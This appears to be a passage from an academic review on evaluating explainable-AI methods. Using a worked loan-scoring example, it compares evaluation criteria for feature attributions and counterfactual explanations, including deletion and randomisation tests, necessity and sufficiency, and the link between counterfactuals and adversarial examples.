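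The replacement value can also determine which attribution method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved this even for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. In a linear model, replacing features with zero gives the best deletion scores to methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value, while adding random noise gives the best scores to methods that use the weights alone. The next table shows how far each kind of replacement moves the loan applicant's score.

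| Replacement | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | +0.5 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Zero | −1.5 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Random increase of 0 to 1 units (average effect) | +0.25 | −0.4 | +0.15 |

Years in the job has the largest effect if the tester uses averages, income has the largest with zeros, and debt has the largest with noise. An attribution could therefore rank first or last depending on a choice unrelated to the bank's model.

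Picard and colleagues found the same problem when they compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier. The deletion rankings changed depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. The insertion rankings were steadier, but about 80% of the methods' insertion scores came from images very unlike the training images, where the network's output may not reflect how it treats real images. Testers can avoid this by retraining the model without the top-ranked features and measuring how much accuracy it loses, but every test then requires training a new model.

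*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), another comparison of attribution methods for images, uses two kinds of replacement for this reason. It also mentions an alternative measure, the minimal deletion set, the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class. Finding that set resembles the search Fernández-Loría and colleagues use to produce counterfactuals, so at least one measure already involves both kinds of explanation.

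### Stability, random weights and planted answers

Similar inputs should usually get similar attributions. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attributions within a distance r of the input:

max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for x. For the loan applicant with r = 0.1, the value is 0.08, which occurs when the debt changes by 1,000 pounds. Lower values are better, but a method that gave every applicant the same attributions would score zero, so a low value is not evidence that the attributions are accurate.

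A randomisation test can expose methods that ignore the model. The tester replaces the model's weights with random numbers and recomputes the attributions. If they hardly change, they cannot be describing what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two methods for explaining image classifiers, failed this test. In the loan example, suppose random weights of 0.2 for income, 0.1 for debt and −0.4 for years replaced the bank's own. The attributions would change to −0.2, 0 and +1.2, so the method would pass. But debt would still get zero, whatever its weight, because this applicant's debt is average. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good attribution method.

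Testers can also plant the right answer in the training data. In a procedure by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers, researchers add a shortcut, such as a word that gives away the label. They confirm that the trained model relies on that word, then check whether the attribution ranks it near the top. A related test compares an explanation with a model simple enough for people to read directly. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) call this the "glass box" method in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*.

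But knowing a model fully does not always determine which attribution is right. Velmurugan and colleagues point out that LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions around the input, measures how important a feature is locally, while SHAP measures how far it shifts the prediction from the average. Tests generally treat both as measures of importance. For the loan applicant, a linear fit would recover the bank's weights and put debt first, at −0.8, whereas SHAP gives debt zero. Both results are correct, but a test that took the weights as the truth would mark SHAP as wrong.

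### The argument for separation

Stefanowski observes that each category of explanation has its own properties and measures, and that researchers have no clear guidelines for judging counterfactuals by any single measure except validity. These observations describe current practice, but the argument that each category needs its own criteria depends on several differences between the two kinds of explanation, some of which support it more strongly than others.

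One difference is the form of the output. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, and a counterfactual is a new input, so a formula for one cannot be applied to the other. This difference requires different measurements but not different criteria. Brevity, for example, is a merit in both, and testers can measure it by counting the features that a counterfactual changes or the features whose attributions exceed some threshold. The debt counterfactual involves one feature, and the attribution for the same refusal involves two.

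Counterfactuals are also easier to check for correctness than attributions. A tester can confirm that a counterfactual is valid with one query to the bank's model. Attributions have no equivalent test because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* puts it, there is no true attribution to measure against. A tester can check that the applicant's attributions add up to −1.4, but a method that assigned the entire gap to income would also pass.

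This difference affects how strong the evidence is, but in both cases the tester is checking whether the explanation is accurate about the model. Some attributions also allow a similar query. Velmurugan and colleagues describe a test called prescriptivity for methods that fit a simple model around the input. The test uses the nearest counterfactual to compare the simple model's decision boundary with the real one. If such a fit overestimated the weight of debt as −0.9, it would predict approval at a debt of 2,222 pounds. The bank's model gives that applicant 1.92 and refuses the loan, which exposes the error.

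A third argument is that many counterfactuals can be correct for the same decision. Furman and colleagues infer from this that no single number can measure how good a counterfactual is. The loan applicant has at least three valid options, so a benchmark cannot simply compare a method's output with one correct answer.

However, attributions have much the same problem. If the starting point for the loan attribution were an applicant with no income, no debt and no years in the job, the numbers would be +1.5 for income, −0.8 for debt and +0.6 for years, so income and years would count in the applicant's favour instead of against. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. For both kinds of explanation, much of the ambiguity comes from a choice the researcher has to make, such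 as the starting point for an attribution or the distance measure for a counterfactual.

Counterfactuals differ from attributions in what a person can do with several right answers. The applicant can choose between paying off debt and waiting, so a varied set of counterfactuals is useful and its diversity is worth scoring. Proximity matters for a similar reason, since a valid change can be far larger than necessary. An attribution offers no options to choose from and no change whose size a tester could measure, so diversity and proximity are separate criteria, not just separate measurements.

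Plausibility is less clear-cut. Many attribution methods run the model on invented inputs, and Velmurugan and colleagues include the realism of these inputs among their criteria. As with unrealistic counterfactuals, the concern is that a model's output for an impossible applicant may reveal little about how it treats real ones. But applicants don't see the invented inputs behind an attribution, whereas a counterfactual shows them one, and they may reject the explanation if that input is unrealistic.

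Actionability is the best argument for separate criteria. An attribution such as "−0.9 for years in the job" is not something an applicant can act out. A tester could check whether the features with the largest attributions are ones the applicant can change, but that would penalise an attribution for accurately showing a deduction for, say, being born abroad. Even counterfactuals need to be actionable only when they are used as advice.

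### An exclusion based on criteria

Velmurugan and colleagues reviewed automatic tests of explanations for tabular data, which means data in rows and columns, like the bank's records. From 11,884 search results they kept 65 papers, and from these they derived 20 criteria. They excluded any paper that evaluates only methods whose sole output is counterfactual or contrastive explanations because, they said, these explanations have specific requirements and so researchers typically judge them by distinct criteria.

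The review's inclusion criterion allows methods with mixed output. For example, the review draws on two papers by Guidotti and colleagues about explanations that combine a rule for the actual decision with counterfactual rules. But its guidelines cover only attributions, rules, sets of features and plots of a feature's effect. Like counterfactuals, rules and sets of features are not lists of numbers, so the form of the output cannot be why the guidelines leave counterfactuals out.

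For the distinct criteria, the review cites *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which shares two of its authors. That paper lists five properties of a good counterfactual:

- proximity;
- plausibility, by which it means leaving features such as race and gender unchanged;
- sparsity;
- diversity;
- feasibility, which requires a counterfactual that the person could realistically reach and that is not on the very edge of the desired class.

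The list does not include validity, although the paper's definition of a counterfactual assumes it. The paper also does not compare its criteria with those for attributions. It is good evidence that counterfactuals have their own requirements, but it does not show that criteria for other explanations are irrelevant to them. One of its five properties, sparsity, also appears in the review, which calls it parsimony and notes that some papers use the other name.

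The review's guidelines weaken the case further. They mark five of the 20 criteria as suitable for explanations of every type:

- completeness: how much of the model's behaviour the explanations capture;
- similarity: whether repeated runs give the same explanation for the same input;
- sensitivity: whether small changes to the input cause only small changes in the explanation;
- synonymity: whether two models that make the same predictions get the same explanations;
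- computation time.

Velmurugan and colleagues meant their reasoning only for the explanation types within their scope, but most of it also applies to counterfactuals. Similarity, for instance, requires only that a tester can tell whether two explanations are identical, which is as easy with two counterfactuals as with two attributions.

The debt counterfactual does better than the attribution on synonymity. Suppose a second bank doubles every weight and sets its threshold at 4.0 instead of 2.0. It makes the same decisions as the first bank, and the debt counterfactual is still 1,250 pounds. The attributions double to −1.0, 0 and −1.8. Their order is unchanged, but a test that compared the raw numbers would show a difference even though the banks' decisions are the same.

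Sensitivity is harder to interpret. Suppose the bank always reports the nearest change to a single feature, by unscaled distance. An applicant who earns 28,000 pounds and otherwise matches the original applicant would have to pay off the whole debt. At 27,900 pounds, even that would not be enough, and the nearest single change would be to earn 16,100 pounds more. A sensitivity test would count such different explanations for a 100-pound difference in income as instability, yet each is correct for its applicant. The criterion is still useful, since people in nearly identical positions may find such different advice unfair, but a poor result does not necessarily mean that the method's explanations are wrong.

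Velmurugan and colleagues also give a practical reason for leaving counterfactuals out. They limited the range of settings so that they could analyse each in depth, and they list the omission of counterfactuals, global explanations and models that people can understand directly as a limitation. This is a sensible way to keep a review manageable, but it justifies only postponing the comparison and does not support the stronger claim that the criteria are distinct.

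### How often reviews leave counterfactuals out

Other surveys omit counterfactuals without taking a position on the criteria. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is about attributions, so it has no need to cover counterfactuals and either excludes them or treats them only briefly.

In *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023) surveyed software for evaluating explanations in general. They searched GitHub, a general search engine and the programme of a major conference, and found 17 toolkits with 86 measures. The toolkits cover only five of the 13 types of explanation in the classification the survey uses, and none covers counterfactuals.

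| Type of explanation | Measures that support it |
|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 52 |
| Feature importance | 51 |
| Localisation (marking the relevant region) | 7 |
| Prototypes | 2 |
| Decision trees and rules | 2 |

Many measures support more than one type of explanation. Le and colleagues regard heatmaps as a two-dimensional form of feature importance, so the figures understate how much attributions dominate. Thirteen of the toolkits support only attributions.

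The survey had no rule excluding counterfactuals. CARLA, a library for evaluating them, had appeared in 2021 but is not among the 17 toolkits. The GitHub search terms were "XAI evaluation" and "explainable AI evaluation", which may well miss a library described in terms of counterfactuals and recourse. Newer software still handles counterfactuals separately. Furman and colleagues built another library for counterfactuals alone, and the earlier tools they compare it with, CARLA and RobustX, are also specific to counterfactuals.

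Keeping to attributions has not made results comparable either. Le and colleagues computed one measure, infidelity, with several toolkits. It is the average of the following quantity over random changes I to the input:

(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

The first term is the change in output that the attributions φ predict, and the rest is the actual change, so a lower value is better. For the same image, model and attribution method, the original code gave 1.21, while three toolkits gave 2.36, 5,735 and 24,780. The toolkits use different random changes by default. All of them ranked the three attribution methods in the same order, but comparing values from two papers that used different software could lead to a meaningless conclusion.

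Dembinsky and colleagues compiled a table of 30 earlier reviews that records whether each one covers only certain explanations or fields. The table gives an idea of how common exclusion is.

| Stated limit | Number of reviews |
|---|---|
| Feature attributions | 5 |
| Counterfactuals | 2 |
| Rules | 1 |
| A field of application or a type of model | 4 |
| None | 18 |

Six of the 30 reviews leave out counterfactuals because they cover only another type of explanation, and two cover only counterfactuals. None states a limit like that of Velmurugan and colleagues, whose review is not in the table and covers several types of explanation but excludes counterfactuals. The true number of reviews without counterfactuals is higher than six, because the 18 reviews with no stated limit, including the survey by Le and colleagues, may not all cover them.

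Bayrak and Bach's review, one of the two on counterfactuals, reports 66 measures, while the longest list in a review restricted to attributions has 27. The reviews count differently, since some group similar measures together, but the literature on evaluating counterfactuals is clearly large enough to include, so a lack of measures cannot explain why other reviews omit it.

### What a reader choosing a method loses

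In their review, Velmurugan and colleagues give the example of a university whose model flags students at risk of failing. The staff want to direct each student to suitable support and have to choose an explanation method. They advise writing a checklist of requirements and counting how many each method meets.

An attribution might show that a student's earlier schooling contributed most to the prediction, which no mentor can change. A counterfactual might show that higher attendance would take the student off the list. If the checklist included "suggests a change the student could make", counterfactual methods could meet it but attributions could not. However, the university cannot use the review to tell a good counterfactual method from a bad one. The staff would need a separate benchmark for that, such as the one by Furman and colleagues, which contains no attribution methods.

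The university could not compare the two kinds of method even on criteria they share. Furman and colleagues report running times for each counterfactual method on their own models and data, so the staff could not fairly compare those times with SHAP figures from another study. The same is true of stability. Röber and colleagues did test attributions and counterfactuals on the same house prices, but a reader who relies on reviews of one type will not find such comparisons.

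In the review's other example, a company uses a model to predict the outcomes of its business processes and wants to know whether the model would make the same prediction without a given feature. The review recommends checking whether attributions identify the features necessary for the prediction. But the company is asking about a changed input, and a counterfactual that changed only that feature and reversed the prediction would show directly that the prediction depended on it. A company that followed the review's guidelines would never consider a method that produces such counterfactuals.

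## The case for one evaluation framework for all explanations

The university's staff could not compare attributions with counterfactuals because researchers had tested them separately. But the staff wanted much the same from both. They wanted explanations that were true to the model, brief, consistent across similar students, and made sense to the mentors who read them. Supporters of a single framework start from these shared aims. They can accept that validity and deletion are different measurements and still hold that both check whether an explanation is faithful.

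A shared list of aims can also reveal neglected tests. Dembinsky and colleagues found six papers that test how much explanations depend on a method's settings, but no published use of this test with counterfactuals. Counterfactuals need the test too, because they can also change with the settings. In the formula of Wachter and colleagues, raising the setting λ from 10 to 100 lowered the debt in the loan applicant's counterfactual from about 2,030 pounds to 1,330.

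### Twelve properties

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 361 papers and sorted the automatic measures in them under twelve properties of a good explanation. They do not treat counterfactuals as a separate type of explanation. In their view, a counterfactual answers a different kind of question but still takes a familiar form, such as a text, a rule or an example.

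| Property | Question | Measure specific to counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is the explanation faithful to the model? | none |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | none |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | none |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | connection to the training data |
| Contrastivity | Does it answer "why not?" or "what if?" | none |
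| Covariate complexity | Can people understand the features it uses? | none |
| Compactness | How short is it? | size of the change |
| Composition | Is the format clear? | none |
| Confidence | Does it include a measure of certainty? | none |
| Context | Does it meet the user's needs? | cost of acting on it |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already know? | none |
| Controllability | Can the user influence it? | none |

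Proximity and sparsity fit under compactness, and the cost of recourse fits under context. Placing the connection measure under continuity is stranger. That measure tests whether a counterfactual is an outlier and whether a continuous path links it to a real case, which is close to plausibility. The other continuity measures test whether similar applicants get similar explanations. A method that always returns a real record would do well on the connection measure but could still give two nearly identical applicants very different records.

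The measures listed under contrastivity are for other kinds of explanation, even though counterfactuals seem to belong there. One measure checks that a heatmap for "crow" differs from a heatmap for "magpie". Validity has no separate entry. The closest measure, listed under completeness, checks that the decision changes when the tester removes the features an explanation marks as relevant.

Even so, the list is useful for seeing what a study has left out. Of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, a third offered only hand-picked examples as evidence. Most of those that measured anything covered only one or two of the twelve properties.

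### Seven aims and 41 groups of measures

Dembinsky and colleagues use a shorter list of seven aims:

- parsimony: the explanation is brief;
- plausibility: it fits human expectations;
- coverage: the method can explain every case;
- fidelity: the explanation reflects the model's reasoning;
- continuity: similar cases get similar explanations;
- consistency: repeated runs give the same explanation;
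- efficiency: the method is fast and works with many models.

Their "plausibility" covers more than a counterfactual's resemblance to the data. They regard fidelity as the foundation because an explanation without it could be completely arbitrary.

They sort the measures from their 362 sources into 41 groups. Of these, 25 apply to attributions and 25, including some of the same ones, apply to example-based explanations, which include counterfactuals and typical cases of a class. The two types have less in common than one might infer from the equal totals. Only 15 of the groups for example-based explanations have direct support in the literature, and Dembinsky and colleagues judge that researchers could adapt the other ten. The 25 groups divide as follows when their entries for the two types are compared.

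| Groups for example-based explanations | Number | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Published uses with both types | 6 | running time, coverage, agreement between repeated runs |
| Published uses with attributions, adaptable to examples | 10 | sensitivity to settings, randomising the model |
| No use with attributions | 9 | validity, minimality, diversity, actionability |

The instances in the first row support using a single framework. A benchmark could report seconds per explanation, or the share of applicants who get an explanation, for attributions and counterfactuals side by side.

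Adapting a test is not always worthwhile. Suppose a counterfactual method ignored the model and still recommended a debt of 1,250 pounds after random weights replaced the bank's. Under the random weights from the earlier example, an applicant with that debt would score −0.19 and be refused. A validity check would catch this method without a separate randomisation test.

All four of the best-known counterfactual criteria are in the last row, so they share aims with attribution tests but no measures.

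| Criterion | Aims it serves | Attribution measure with a shared aim |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | fidelity | deletion |
| Minimality (proximity and sparsity) | parsimony, plausibility | number of important features |
| Diversity | plausibility | whether different inputs get different attributions |
| Actionability | plausibility, fidelity | match with a known or human-annotated answer |

Putting two scores under the same heading does not make them comparable. The debt counterfactual has a validity of 1 because the bank would approve the changed application. The deletion curve for the applicant's attributions averages 1.0 above the starting score. The numbers match, but the first is a success rate and the second is a difference in credit score.

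Some researchers rescale each measure so that a random explanation gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, though Dembinsky and colleagues find no consensus on how to combine measures. Rescaling would not help the applicant tell which explanation was more useful. Both would get 1, because the attributions put the features in the best possible order for deletion and the counterfactual is valid.

The same measure can mean different things for different types of explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues describe size as the number of relevant features in an attribution, but as the number of examples in an example-based explanation. The loan attribution has a size of two. A single counterfactual has a size of one even if it changes all three features, while a set of three counterfactuals that each change one feature has a size of three.

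Treating actionability as a part of fidelity is harder to defend, because a counterfactual that changes an applicant's country of birth can describe the bank's model accurately even though the applicant cannot act on it.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Some researchers have looked for quantities that apply to both kinds of explanation. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, propose two, which they define for a feature's current value:

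necessity = P(the decision changes when only this feature changes)

sufficiency = P(the decision stays the same when this feature keeps its value and the others vary)

Both probabilities depend on a context, the set of cases the researcher considers. For the loan applicant, the context could be every combination of an income of 30,000, 40,000 or 50,000 pounds, a debt of zero, 10,000 or 20,000 pounds, and 2, 5 or 8 years in the job. If these 27 cases are equally likely, their averages match the average applicant, so the attributions stay the same.

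If only the debt changes, the applicant gets the loan with no debt (a score of 2.1) but not with 20,000 pounds, so the necessity of the current debt is 0.5. If only the time in the job changes, both alternatives lead to approval, so its necessity is 1. Calculating sufficiency means holding the debt at 10,000 pounds and letting the rest vary. The bank refuses two of those nine cases, and five of nine when the time in the job is held at two years instead.

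| Current value | Attribution | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 30,000 pounds | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Debt of 10,000 pounds | 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Two years in the job | −0.9 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The years in the job rank first in all three columns. But the debt, which has an attribution of zero, is as necessary to the refusal as the income. The results also depend heavily on the context. If the alternatives to two years were one and three instead of five and eight, neither would lead to approval, and the necessity of the years would fall from 1 to 0.

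Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) prove in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* that Shapley values are built from sufficiency. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which fixing that feature raises the probability of the decision. In the loan example, the bank refuses 26% of the 27 cases. Fixing the debt first lowers the refusal rate to 22%, while fixing it after the income and the years raises the rate from 67% to 100%. Averaged over every order, the debt contributes 0.12 to the refusal and the years contribute 0.45.

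They fit counterfactuals into the same scheme:

minimise cost(c) subject to P(approval | c) ≥ τ

Here c is a change and τ is the required probability. If nothing else varies, lowering the debt to 1,250 pounds makes approval certain, and so does staying in the job 2.33 years longer. Sufficiency for approval therefore cannot distinguish between two valid counterfactuals, so we must use the cost function to choose between them.

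"Necessity" has more than one definition, however. Watson and colleagues define it as the share of cases with a given outcome that have the feature value in question. The bank refuses seven of the 27 cases. Two of those seven have a debt of 10,000 pounds and five have two years in the job, so the necessities are 0.29 and 0.71 instead of 0.5 and 1. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) is closer to Mothilal and colleagues in using the word for features that change the prediction when altered. It notes that some logic-based work calls sets of such features contrastive explanations.

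Mothilal and colleagues tested the features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest on three datasets about income and credit. They used two counterfactual methods, DiCE and a version of Wachter and colleagues' method, to try to reverse decisions by changing only one of the top three features. On German credit data, which has 20 features, this worked less than half the time for every top feature, and often less than 30% of the time. Changing the features outside the top three worked almost every time, but the methods then had 17 features to change instead of one.

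To test sufficiency, they held one top feature fixed and let the methods change the rest. The score is the success rate for finding counterfactuals with all features free, minus the rate with that feature fixed. The score was close to zero on two of the datasets. On the third, the lender's grade for each loan dominated the predictions, yet even its sufficiency stayed below 20% when DiCE generated the counterfactuals.

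These figures are low partly because the experiment measured whether a search could find any way around the fixed feature, whereas the definition of sufficiency measures how often the refusal survives other changes. In the loan example, a search can reverse the refusal by extending the time in the job when the debt is fixed, or by paying off the debt when the years are fixed. Both features would therefore get a sufficiency of zero, although the definition gives them 0.22 and 0.56. The results are good evidence that a "most important" feature need not be decisive, but weaker evidence that attributions are wrong.

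Mothilal and colleagues also converted counterfactuals into importance scores by counting how often each feature changes. On the German data, the features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th were DiCE's top two for 98% of people. But scores from the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues agreed more with LIME and SHAP than with DiCE, so the disagreement was not simply between attributions and counterfactuals. Mothilal and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of explanation complement each other and that analysts should consider both.

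Watson and colleagues used their measures to compare methods of both kinds with their own, LENS, which searches every combination of features. On credit and spam data, LENS's feature sets had higher sufficiency than sets of the same size made up of SHAP's top features. LENS also found lower-cost changes than DiCE for most of 50 people in the Adult dataset. However, although the measures apply to all the methods, only LENS was designed to do well on them. It searches directly for high sufficiency and low cost, while SHAP spreads credit over all features and DiCE also aims for diversity.

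### Testing attributions with counterfactuals

A second link runs in one direction, with counterfactuals used to evaluate attributions. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, propose this to remedy a flaw in deletion tests. Two reviews might differ only in their last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other, and a model might classify the first as positive and the second as negative. An attribution method correctly picks the last word in both. Deleting that word leaves two identical texts, which the model must put in the same class, so the test counts the attribution as a failure for one of the reviews.

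Ge and colleagues replace the chosen features instead of deleting them. They search for a counterfactual that changes only the features an explanation ranks highest, then calculate:

score = validity / proximity

Validity is the share of cases in which the search reverses the decision, and proximity is the average distance the input must move. An explanation scores well if small changes to its top features reverse the decision.

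For the loan applicant, SHAP ranks years in the job first. The shortest successful change is 2.33 years, so the score is 1/2.33 = 0.43. A linear fit that ranked debt first would score 1/0.875 = 1.14. Using the scaled distance from the earlier table reverses the order, giving 0.86 for years and 0.57 for debt. Like a counterfactual, the test requires choosing a distance, though it avoids deletion's problem of choosing a replacement value.

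Ge and colleagues tested their score on logistic regressions, simple models whose important features they could read off directly. They ranked six sources of explanations, including random choice and the logistic regression itself, by how many of those features each recovered. On the Adult dataset, their score reproduced this ranking exactly. On film reviews, the rank correlation was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for the best deletion measure.

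The new score's advantage over the deletion measure is small. Six sources make only 15 pairs, and on the film reviews the new score ordered 14 of them correctly, compared with 13 for the deletion measure. On the Adult data, the version that used only the model's decisions gave every counterfactual the same distance because each one changed a single category, so proximity had no effect on that ranking.

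Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) later applied the same idea to language models in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*. They tested attribution methods on Gemma-2b, a small model they used to classify texts. They masked the 10% of words or word parts that a method ranked highest, and a second language model filled the gaps with text meant to produce the foil, Gemma-2b's second choice of label. If the label did not change, they masked another 10%, up to half the text. They considered the method that required the least masking the most faithful.

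Rewriting kept the texts natural. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, putting a placeholder in the positions chosen by KernelSHAP, a form of SHAP, made 99.8% of the inputs abnormal, compared with between 1.7% and 6.4% for rewriting. For a version trained on the classification task, few inputs were abnormal regardless of the replacement method.

On one sentiment dataset, simple gradient-based methods reversed the task-trained model's label after masking about a third of the text on average. KernelSHAP needed about 45%, no better than choosing words at random. These averages understate the differences between methods, because a text whose label never changed counted as 50%. The test also depends on what the second model writes in place of the masked words. It could reverse a review's label by replacing a neutral word with "terrible", even if the neutral word played no part in the original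 decision.

### What a bridge leaves out

Those who favour separate criteria can reply that each of these tests evaluates only the part of an explanation that it can translate. Ge and colleagues use an attribution's top features and ignore its numbers. The loan attribution would get the same score if it gave years in the job a value of −9 instead of −0.9, even though the numbers would no longer add up to the applicant's shortfall.

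The test used by Ge and colleagues discards even more of a counterfactual explanation. Their ranking included one counterfactual method, Decision Boundary, which samples inputs around the original and picks one that gets a different decision while changing as few features as possible. The test kept only which features had changed and searched for new values itself. For the loan applicant, it would keep "debt" and discard "1,250 pounds", the part that a person could check or act on.

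On the Adult data, the method's validity in this test was only 27%, although it selects inputs that have already crossed the decision boundary. The score was probably low because the test allowed only one feature to change. It measures how well a single feature from the counterfactual works as an attribution, not how often the counterfactual itself was valid.

Converting counterfactuals into importance scores, as Mothilal and colleagues did, has a similar drawback. The applicant's three single changes would give income, debt and years a third of the importance each, and would still do so if each change were ten times larger than necessary.

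The reply is persuasive against a single overall score, but less so against using a bridge for a narrower purpose. Someone who reads "most important feature" as "the feature to change" needs to know that changing it may not reverse the decision. A necessity test can show this without evaluating the rest of the attribution.

### A common task

Researchers could avoid translation by giving people either kind of explanation and setting everyone the same task. For example, the share of the bank's decisions that people predict correctly means the same thing whichever explanation they read. Röber and colleagues made a fair comparison of this kind in their house price study. They found no significant differences between attributions and counterfactuals, but this is not evidence that the two are equally good.

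The choice of test cases can decide the result. Suppose a study asks people about two new applicants who each earn 30,000 pounds. The first owes 10,000 pounds and has been in the job for five years, which gives a score of 2.2. People who saw the original attribution have good reason to expect approval, because it showed that the short time in the job accounted for most of the shortfall. The debt counterfactual would not help people predict this.

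The second applicant owes 1,000 pounds and has been in the job for two years, which gives a score of 2.02. People who saw the counterfactual would probably predict approval, while those who saw an attribution of zero for debt would probably predict a refusal. A test would favour attributions if most of its cases were like the first applicant, and counterfactuals if most were like the second. Drawing the cases at random from the bank's real applicants would at least stop the researcher from deciding the result by choosing the cases.

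The wording of the task matters as much. People can answer "What is the least this applicant could change to get the loan?" almost by repeating a counterfactual, and "What set this applicant apart from the average one?" by repeating an attribution. A fair task has to come from something people need to do, such as advising an applicant or finding a fault in the model. Few studies get that close to real use. Nauta and colleagues found that 22% of the papers introducing a method included a user study, and only 23% of those studies involved experts in the field.

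They also describe a cheaper substitute, the simulated user study, where researchers construct data so that a program can score how useful an explanation is for a task. To compare attributions with counterfactuals this way, researchers would have to program the simulated user to interpret each kind. A rule such as "change the feature with the largest attribution" would bring back the translation that the common task was meant to avoid.

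## Does a valid counterfactual describe the model faithfully?

Dembinsky and colleagues list validity among the tests of fidelity, as if a counterfactual that gets the desired output must describe the model accurately. Some researchers think validity guarantees faithfulness, while others think it shows very little about it.

### What validity guarantees

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) give a precise version of the first view in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. They call a tool inherently faithful if running the model can show whether the tool's main claim is true, and if the explanation reports that result instead of an approximation. A counterfactual method that accepts an input change only if it alters the model's decision fits this definition, so they describe its valid outputs as "faithful by construction".

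For the loan applicant, the guarantee is only that the bank's model approves someone who earns 30,000 pounds, owes 1,250 pounds and has 2 years in the job. That person scores exactly 2.0, so this holds as long as the bank keeps the model. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who owes 1,300 pounds or earns 28,000, and it doesn't explain why the bank refused the original application. Kim and colleagues accept that such outputs may be less informative than other explanations.

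### True statements that mislead

The debt counterfactual leaves out that earning 14,000 pounds more or staying 2.33 years longer in the job would also have been enough. An applicant who hears only about debt may conclude that debt was the whole problem.

Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, trace this kind of omission to the way methods choose a single counterfactual. A method has to combine several criteria, and researchers rarely defend the combination they use, so someone else's unexplained choice determines which of several true statements the applicant hears. Laugel and colleagues favour offering several different counterfactuals, which would help, although the list can still be incomplete. Sullivan (2024) warns in *SIDEs* that a provider can also show only explanations that make a model look better than it is.

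A counterfactual can also include changes that had no effect. Freiesleben (2020) points out in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that this may happen when a valid input is not the closest one. Suppose the applicant is a woman and the bank records gender but its model ignores it. "If you had owed 1,250 pounds and been a man, you would have got the loan" is true, but it falsely suggests discrimination. A tester can catch this by undoing each change separately. Changing the gender back leaves the loan approved, so gender doesn't belong in the explanation.

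### Adversarial examples

Wachter and colleagues' formula can also generate adversarial examples. In a lending example from Freiesleben, an applicant gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she does. In images, the change can be too small for a person to see. Such inputs can score perfectly on validity and very well on proximity, but they don't give people an understandable reason for the decision.

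Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that the two are formally equivalent but argue that they differ in meaning. People understand a change in debt, but a list of altered pixel values means nothing to them.

Freiesleben rejects the equivalence with a thought experiment. Imagine an image classifier that is right about every image that has a correct label. It would still be possible to find the closest image to a given 3 that the classifier labels as a 9, and that image would really show a 9. Counterfactuals would therefore exist, but adversarial examples would not, because nothing could fool the classifier. This leads to two definitions:

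- counterfactual: the closest x′ for which f(x′) ≠ f(x);
- adversarial example: any x′ within a distance ε of x for which f(x′) ≠ f(x) and f(x′) is wrong.

An input can be both a valid counterfactual and an adversarial example. Freiesleben expects this to be common with images, because the training data cover only a tiny part of all possible images. The nearest input that the model labels differently is therefore likely to be one on which the model is unreliable. The problem is smaller for tables with a few meaningful columns.

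The definition is hard to apply to loans. A slightly altered 3 is visibly still a 3, but nobody knows whether an imaginary applicant with a debt of 1,250 pounds would repay the bank. A tester therefore can't establish directly whether the debt counterfactual is adversarial.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare the methods mathematically. For a linear score with weights w, they show that with a suitable λ the method of Wachter and colleagues makes this change:

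x′ − x = (s − f(x)) w / ‖w‖²

Here s is the target score and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools a classifier, makes the same change if s is the decision threshold. In the loan model, the shortfall is 0.7 and the squared weights add up to 0.98, which gives the L2-nearest counterfactual from the earlier table, where all three features change. An honest adviser and a fraudster could therefore arrive at the same application, though the adviser's client would make the changes and the fraudster would only claim to have made them.

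Pawelczyk and colleagues also found this similarity in experiments with real data. For a neural network trained on the Adult dataset, they compared how much each counterfactual method and adversarial attack changed each feature. The method of Wachter and colleagues had average rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.93 with two attacks that also follow the model's gradients. CCHVAE, which searches with an autoencoder, had a correlation of 0.98 with an attack that also uses a generative model. Correlations between gradient-based and generative methods were lower, from 0.63 to 0.74.

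These results do not refute Freiesleben. Pawelczyk and colleagues count whatever an attack method produces as an adversarial example, without checking whether the model's new answer is wrong. They also let every feature change, including those a recourse method would hold fixed. Their work shows that validity and proximity are not enough to distinguish an explanation from an attack, but it does not show that all counterfactuals are attacks.

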